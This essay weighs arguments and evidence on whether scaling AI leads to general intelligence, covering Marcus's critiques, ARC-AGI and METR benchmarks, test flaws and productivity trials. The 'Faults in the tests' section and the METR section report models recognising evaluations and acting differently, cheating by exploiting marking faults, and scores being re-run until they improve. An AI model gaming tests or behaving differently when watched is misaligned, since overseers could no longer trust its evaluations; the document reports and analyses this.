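Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on cases that don't. The world keeps producing unfamiliar cases, and a general intelligence must cope with them. He concludes that a neural network alone, however large, will not be generally intelligent.

Marcus has used the same example for decades to illustrate the first premise. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training set ends in 0. Given a number that ends in 1, it is likely to output 0 as the last digit, because that digit was always 0 in training. A person sees the rule "copy each digit" and applies it. He wants systems that can represent such rules explicitly and apply them to any input, an ability researchers call symbolic reasoning.

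Guerzhoy separates two readings of Marcus's position. The first is that current networks cannot reason symbolically, though a better design might. The second is that symbolic reasoning is beyond what any system of this type can compute, at any scale. The second reading, if true, would refute the extended-methods claim, but nobody has proved it. The human brain is also a network of neurons and does some symbolic reasoning, so anyone who defends the second reading has to explain what the brain has that an artificial network could not have.

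Companies can reply that with enough training data, fewer tasks are unfamiliar, and that a system might do nearly all paid work without extrapolating far. Marcus can answer that the unfamiliar cases are often the expensive or dangerous ones. Tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks.

The other reply is that an agent does not have to copy the number itself, because it can write and run a one-line program that handles every input correctly. This is a modest version of the hybrid design Marcus favours. If such hybrids reach AGI, the companies will have been right that their products could get there, even though Marcus was right about the limits of neural networks.

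*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, makes a harsher version of this argument. It asks why language models, with nearly all written knowledge available to them, have not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. One counterexample would answer that challenge, and Brockman's story of the physicist's problem would be a candidate if independent experts confirmed it. However, one success would not show that a model can produce such ideas reliably.

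### Slow learning, and none after release

People need much less practice than machines. The Transformer article reports that its writer learned to drive with 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The forum post roughly calculates that people learn the strategy game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A professional would have about 23 years of practice, even on the absurdly generous assumption that they had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35.

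The argument from learning combines this slowness with the fixed weights of a released model:

- Premise 1: General intelligence requires learning new things quickly, from little experience, for as long as one works.
- Premise 2: Current systems learn slowly, and after release their weights stay fixed.
- Premise 3: More computing power changes neither fact.
- Conclusion: Scaling current systems will not produce general intelligence.

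Several prominent people hold some version of this view. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both said that a main reason to expect AGI later than the companies do is that current models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. Sutskever says that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer.

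Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. People who think computing power is overrated cannot easily cite him for support, because "The Bitter Lesson", an essay he wrote, argues that general methods with a lot of computation usually outperform attempts to build in human knowledge.

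The gap is somewhat smaller than the figures for practice imply, because a learner driver has already spent about sixteen years watching objects move, and evolution shaped the brain before that. A company also pays for training once and can then run many copies, while every human driver has to learn separately. A method that is thousands of times less efficient can therefore still be cheaper if enough people use the result.

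But copying doesn't help where the experience is missing. The forum post gives the example of psychotherapy sessions, which therapists seldom record for privacy reasons. Copying also doesn't help when conditions change. Some leading StarCraft players think AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who played it repeatedly learned to beat it, while its weights stayed the same.

The companies' best answer is that a model can learn without changing its weights, from examples in its input or from notes it keeps. Brockman thinks this is enough, but Reynolds disagrees. It clearly works for learning a client's preferences or the layout of a program. It is much less certain that it works for a skill that takes a person months of practice, and Hassabis still lists continual learning among the missing pieces.

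The forum post goes much further. Its author puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, partly because nobody knows how to make AI learn from video as well as it learns from text. Yet the author says in a footnote that the point is not that a solution within seven years is very unlikely, but that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Not knowing when is as good a reason to distrust a probability below 1 in 1,000 as it is to distrust a confident date for AGI.

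### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument. It claims to prove mathematically that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast with the complexity of the situations for anyone ever to supply them.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program of limited size that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

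Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to situation s, B_s is the set of human-like responses, and B is the set of all possible responses. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, increases, but only slowly. If one response in four is human-like, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time.

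The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies data and promises that either a small, efficient program can predict it perfectly or no small program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, ran it on the puzzle's data, and tested the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold; otherwise the second would. This would efficiently solve an intractable puzzle, which is a contradiction, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately.

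Guerzhoy (2024) points out a flaw in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The argument begins with samples of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any data a computer could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

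Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were valid, would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The steps are the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs more than a decade ago. The same steps would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

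A defender might say that human behaviour does include the hard cases, since a person with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the person's written steps. If the data leave out a cipher's secret key, the learner will fail, but so would any person without the key. AGI also probably does not require imitating people, since a program can play excellent chess without predicting what a human player would do.

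This reply defeats the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and allow for networks whose design happens to suit that behaviour. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also raises a more general problem for the view that producing a human-level language user is intractable. Evolution, a physical process, produced one, so either the task is tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

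### What the sceptics are building

World models have attracted the most visible investment. AMI Labs has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and develops a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A JEPA compresses its input into an abstract description and then predicts the next description, whereas a video generator predicts every pixel of the next frame. The description can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, and keep what matters for action.

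A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before on command. That is a real result, but planning with world models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks, according to the Transformer article. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that research from LeCun's own circle supported JEPA's training target in theory but found that current models remain brittle. World Labs, another company in the field, has released its Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. The launch is not evidence of general intelligence, just as a chatbot launch would not be.

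Researchers who favour pure reinforcement learning want systems that learn by trial and error without first copying people. AlphaStar is a discouraging precedent because it could not learn StarCraft II that way and had to start with a large collection of human games. A learned world model might help by letting the system try actions in simulation first.

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules. Their purely rule-based predecessors date from the 1970s, when researchers questioned doctors about bacterial infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words. In today's hybrids, the neural network is meant to supply that knowledge. Transformer describes some of the alternatives to scaling as still largely theoretical, and says language models may reach AGI, however defined, before any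 of those alternatives matures.

### Which versions of the claim are at risk

| Argument | Does it count against scale alone? | Does it count against extended methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Only if error rates stop falling | No, if agents can check and repair their work |
| No world model | Yes, if developers train mainly on text | Only if the fix lies outside today's family of methods |
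| Failure outside the training data | Yes | Only if no neural network can reason symbolically |
| Slow learning and fixed weights | Yes | Not if research finds a way for models to keep learning |
| Intractability | It would, but the proof fails | It would, but the proof fails |

Before he left Meta, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ...", and Hassabis could agree with that. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 LeCun thought large language models were a dead end, which is a much stronger claim. But JEPA is also deep learning, and Google DeepMind announced its own world-model project in early 2025. If world models turn out to be necessary, the large companies can adopt them too.

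The self-improvement claim is harder to dismiss on these grounds. According to the forum post, research changes so constantly that a system must be able to adapt from a few examples to do it. That may well be true of choosing a research direction, but much of the work consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the measurements, where the system gets quick and reliable feedback. If LeCun is right that language models excel at coding and mathematics, a system without a world model might still help researchers build one.

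## Tests: puzzles, examinations and long tasks

Anyone can check the sceptics' predictions by giving a model unfamiliar problems or long jobs and counting its failures. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. During 2026 the best models came close to full marks on several benchmarks that earlier models had failed almost completely. How far this supports the companies' claims depends on what the benchmarks measure. Some scores also depend heavily on the software around the model.

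### Puzzles that memory should not solve

François Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019, together with his argument that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas about objects and shapes. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private, so a model should not be able to succeed by recalling answers or learning patterns from many similar cases.

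ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps this format but requires several steps of reasoning. People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 on one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a handful of actions but no instructions, so it has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, which combine its rules in harder and harder ways. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

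At launch, the best model scored 0.50% on these games (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Eight months later, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed a score of 100%, a faster rise than on the older tests.

| Test | Early result | Later results | Best by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 53.5% (contest, 2024); nearly 80% (OpenAI's o3-preview, December 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
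| ARC-AGI-2 | About 16% (Grok 4, August 2025) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 30.2% (Claude Opus 5), both July 2026 | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The o3-preview and Grok 4 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The GPT-5.2 Pro figure is OpenAI's own, reported by Buntz (2025) in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*.

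The history of ARC-AGI-1 counts against the scale-alone claim as someone might have stated it in 2023. From 2019 to 2024, developers made pre-trained models vastly larger, but the models hardly improved on the puzzles. Scores rose once OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

The later scores are harder to interpret because developers found a way around the protection against memorising. A model can invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train on its own successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, most of the private ones will resemble puzzles the model has trained on, even though it has never seen them. The foundation believes this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether on purpose or not. While testing Google's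 Gemini 3, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct ARC colours (green for 3, magenta for 6), although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, concludes that the reasoning of leading models is still limited by what their training covered.

Results from smaller models fit this suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the earlier puzzles measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, the model would probably have scored higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though some of the gap may come from how the foundation runs them.

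### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on both the levels it finishes and how few actions it takes. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the model takes *a* actions, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², so a model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25% (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). A model that takes three times as many scores 11%. A model could therefore finish every level of every game and still get a low score. Later levels count for more (*Schema*, 2026).

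The human standard is also higher than it sounds. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set h at the median for those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't lower it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

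ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. The Standard harness discards Astra's private reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning between moves and to condense the record of a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

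News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. As a rough comparison for the other harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Astra is far ahead of Sol under either condition.

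OpenAI argues that its settings match the way customers use its models, and that discarding a model's reasoning forces it to work out the game again at every move. ARC Prize answered, as The Decoder reported, that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair. Both arguments are good, but the Provider Adapter is better for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking, while the Standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% in the Standard harness in November, and 97.7% with Anthropic's own features.

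The gap between the two scores seems to come mostly from memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably comes from keeping a better record of the game. Neither harness changes Astra's weights, so Brockman is right that a system can learn the rules of a new game without changing them. But when Astra had to choose what to write down, it lost more than a third of its score, which supports Reynolds's low opinion of notes. The games were designed to take a person about 20 minutes at most, so neither result is much evidence about skills that take months to learn.

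Astra in the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a model that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person. Astra wrote its own algebraic shorthand for each game's objects and rules. The result is some evidence against Marcus's prediction that models will fail unpredictably on unfamiliar cases.

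The result falls well short of demonstrating generality. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize says explicitly that it is not calling Astra AGI. Twenty-five of the games had been public for months, and testing with either harness cannot rule out that OpenAI trained on thousands of imitations. The Next Web also reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of other tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. A large improvement in general ability should have raised that score too.

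This efficiency is also measured in moves, not money. If OpenAI's better run covered each of the 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.2%, but it cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built. The model had this ability in July, and the official score didn't reveal it. A government tester who uses plain software to judge whether a model is dangerous may therefore underrate what a determined user could get out of it.

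### Examinations and office work

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5.2 solved 32% of the current version. Astra reached 97.6%, as ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now gives the best score as 100%. The test can no longer separate the best models, or show how much further they might go. (Whether models can solve problems whose answers nobody knows is a matter for the evidence from scientific use.)

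The best models still miss some questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The top score in Buntz's December 2025 comparison was 41%. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, and in November Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. These figures are not strictly comparable, since tools such as web search help with questions of fact. Astra, which came first at unfamiliar games in September, scored only 57.2% with tools, well behind Fable 5.2.

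OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer, for example by filling in forms or editing documents. On version 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. On the newer version 2.1, Fable 5.2 scores 89% if partly finished tasks earn partial credit and 55% if only fully finished tasks count, according to Mowshowitz. An employer who has to find and complete the unfinished work will care more about the 55%.

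The contrast with the puzzles is even greater in legal work. Mowshowitz lists scores of 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for Astra on the Legal Agent Benchmark. On Harvey LAB-AA, another legal test, a submission must meet every requirement, and a material factual error such as an invented citation results in a zero. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA. That is fast progress, but models do not seem close to mastering the test.

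OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the comparison uses Astra's score on 122 tasks and Fable's on 113, because the leaderboard dropped nine tasks in which another model had replaced Fable. Including those nine could raise or lower Fable's average by a few points.

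### Faults in the tests

Public test questions end up in training data, so a model may have already seen the answers. Small changes to a question can reveal this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, cites studies in which scores shifted drastically when researchers paraphrased questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems.

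The marking can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, gives a model faults in real software to repair and runs automatic tests on each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. If the faulty tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about 80% in December 2025, so if progress in programming seemed to be levelling off, the faulty tests may have been the reason. On the same assumption, a score well above 84% would suggest that a model had memorised answers.

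Safety measures also complicate testing. Fable 5 refuses some questions touching on dangerous subjects, and in certain set-ups the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable alone and measuring what a customer would get. Artificial Analysis found refusals or replacements in 9% of the tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, more than the roughly seven points separating Fable from the next model.

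Companies choose which results to publish, and sometimes change them. According to The Next Web, a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered figures. One of them, the rate at which Astra made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call the practice of re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less critical, saying that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. Both explanations may be true, and outsiders can't tell which accounts for a given change without the test records.

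Some models now recognise that they are taking a test. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated business. It reported that Fable 5.2 identified the test, suspected that failing suppliers and customer complaints were traps, and did poorly because it took so little financial risk. This makes its result a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. A model that behaves especially well because it suspects a test would be a more serious problem for regulators.

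Even a clean, well-marked test may not measure the ability it is named for. Psychologists call this the question of construct validity. A person who does well in a mathematics examination can usually do other mathematics, but assuming the same of a model requires evidence. ARC-AGI-3, for example, was meant to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that perception governs the results. People see each frame as a picture, while the models in OpenAI's experiments received it as text, so a low score may partly reflect trouble reading the board.

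Kearns looked for abilities that lie behind many test scores. Psychologists do this for people with factor analysis, which finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. When researchers apply it to language models, he argues, the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for the model's size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Methods derived from scaling laws, on the other hand, ignore measurement error and fit the particular tests too closely. In Kearns's own statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error. On data from a public leaderboard, it predicted results on unseen tests better than the scaling-law approach. The data cover openly available models, so his findings are less certain to hold for the largest commercial systems. They are still a reason to be cautious about measuring general ability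 with a single number.

### One number for many tests

Such a number is nevertheless useful, because developers exhaust individual tests so quickly. Epoch AI puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old and new tests through models that took both, much as an examination board might compare two years' papers through pupils who sat both of them. Each model gets a score C for ability. Each test gets a difficulty D and a steepness s, and the expected result is

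score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose that a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 136 should score about 6%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and one at 164 about 94%. (Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.)

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, the test in the example would go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in two years. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reasoning, because companies largely stopped building their best models without it after early 2025, but like the history of ARC-AGI-1, it supports the extended-methods claim.

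The pace may have increased. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Mowshowitz gives 173.4 for Fable 5.2 in November. At the earlier rate, that gain of about eleven points would have taken about nine months instead of five. However, each estimate is uncertain by about three points either way, and Epoch re-estimates the scale as it adds results.

The ECI can't measure how far away AGI is, because no value on its scale corresponds to AGI and the scale has no natural top. It also has the same gaps as its tests, which may hardly measure learning on the job.

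### How long a job can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures ability in units that are easier to understand. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated rate of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a computer can mark the result.
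2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates.
3. An agent makes six attempts at every task. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the marking program.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes smoothly down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

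A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster.

Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which reports on a larger set of tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, compared with 289 on the original tasks. The original estimate could have been anywhere from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the new one from 170 to 729. On the new tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time depends on the tasks used, and for the period since 2023 it was 165 days on the original set.

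Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a very low standard. In May 2026, commentators joked that the only wall AI had hit was people's ability to measure it. Marcus replied that this was an artefact of "artificially lowered expectations" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*). He said the systems would be nowhere near the limit of the test if the required success rate were 95%.

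The curve for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks lets us check this. METR's 80% horizon for the model was just 27 minutes. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% horizon. At the 50% horizon the model has one success for each failure, and at 80% it has four. To get from one to four, the task has to be 289/27 = 10.7 times shorter, which makes k about 0.58. A success rate of 95% means 19 successes for each failure, and on the same curve the task must then be about 154 times shorter than 289 minutes. That is slightly under two minutes. At 99% the curve gives seven seconds.

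Marcus is right about the numbers. METR credits one model with nearly five hours of work, but at the reliability most employers would want, its horizon is two minutes. The newer Claude Mythos Preview does better, but Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who put its horizon at under four hours for 80% reliability and under five minutes for 99%.

It is less clear what the two task lengths mean. Opus 4.5 completed 289-minute tasks half the time. If it failed only because small mistakes piled up at a steady rate, as in LeCun's argument, it should have completed 93-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR found that it reached 80% only on 27-minute tasks. The model fails at short tasks much more often than it would with a steady error rate, so something else must be causing many of those failures.

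Mowshowitz thinks this is because models can't do certain tasks at all, even quick ones, but do others, including some very long ones, more and more reliably. METR's data for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few impossible or faulty short tasks are enough to lower the 95% horizon. METR publishes no 99% horizon for the same reason. In a set of 228 tasks, three broken ones would keep even a perfect agent below 99%.

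This reply weakens Marcus's conclusion but doesn't refute it. If the model fails at recognisable kinds of work, a company can give that work to people and trust the model with the rest. Where software can check the results, it can also discard or retry bad attempts. Neither remedy helps if nobody knows in advance which tasks will fail and nobody can easily check the answers. And an AI that can never do a third of the tasks of a certain length doesn't meet a definition of AGI that covers nearly all intellectual work, even if it does the other tasks dependably.

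The reliability gap may also close with time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. A two-minute horizon would need a little over seven doublings to reach 289 minutes, which would take between 1.8 and 2.6 years at the recent rates. The problem Marcus identified would then be a delay of a couple of years, though nobody has tested METR's assumption at 95%. OpenAI has begun to report a measure closer to what he asks for. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK.

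The success rate that matters depends on who is using the model. An accountant needs a rate well above 95%, while a criminal who can attack a hundred companies may be satisfied with 5%. The 50% horizon therefore overstates a model's value as an employee and may understate the danger it poses.

METR can no longer measure the best models' 50% time horizons. It estimated Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more (range 8.5 to 55 hours) and warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even the enlarged task set was nearly exhausted. METR was among the outside testers of Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan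 Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but the article gives no time horizon.

Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard the results as robust. Counting these attempts as failures may understate what the model could do without cheating, excluding them leaves fewer attempts to judge by, and counting them as successes would credit the model with work it didn't do.

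All these figures come from unusually tidy tasks. METR's tasks include full instructions, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the company could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. METR found similar rates of growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The people who maintain a program may reject code that passes every test.

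## Reports from use: workplaces, software and science

Most real work is messier than a benchmark, so the effect of AI on people's jobs is in some ways a better test of general ability. If the products were close to AGI, people who use them should get far more done in many kinds of work. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomised trial, which assigns AI to people or tasks at random. Trials take a long time to run and publish, so the best-designed studies tend to cover the oldest models.

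### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial in software, run by METR. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, of about two hours each, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

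The slowdown was found with early 2025 tools on projects the developers knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing beyond those conditions. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is the more lasting problem, because much of what companies and customers report about AI consists of people's own estimates of time saved.

An older set of experiments suggests the opposite. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an early code-completion tool. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error is wide, from about 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues object to this kind of measure because a developer with AI may split one job into several smaller ones, which raises the count without more work getting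 done. In METR's trial, developers defined each job before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (range −38% to +9%) and 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%), so neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

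This can matter a lot. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour jobs, which AI shortens by 10%, and one 20-hour job, which AI shortens to two hours. AI would cut the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer keeps the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Nobody knows how many such jobs METR's developers left out. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to make the estimate high.

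People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They also said the tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results can be true, since that estimate is of value and the trial measured speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group, which is a good reason to discount the other groups' estimates.

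The most relevant trial outside software took place in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

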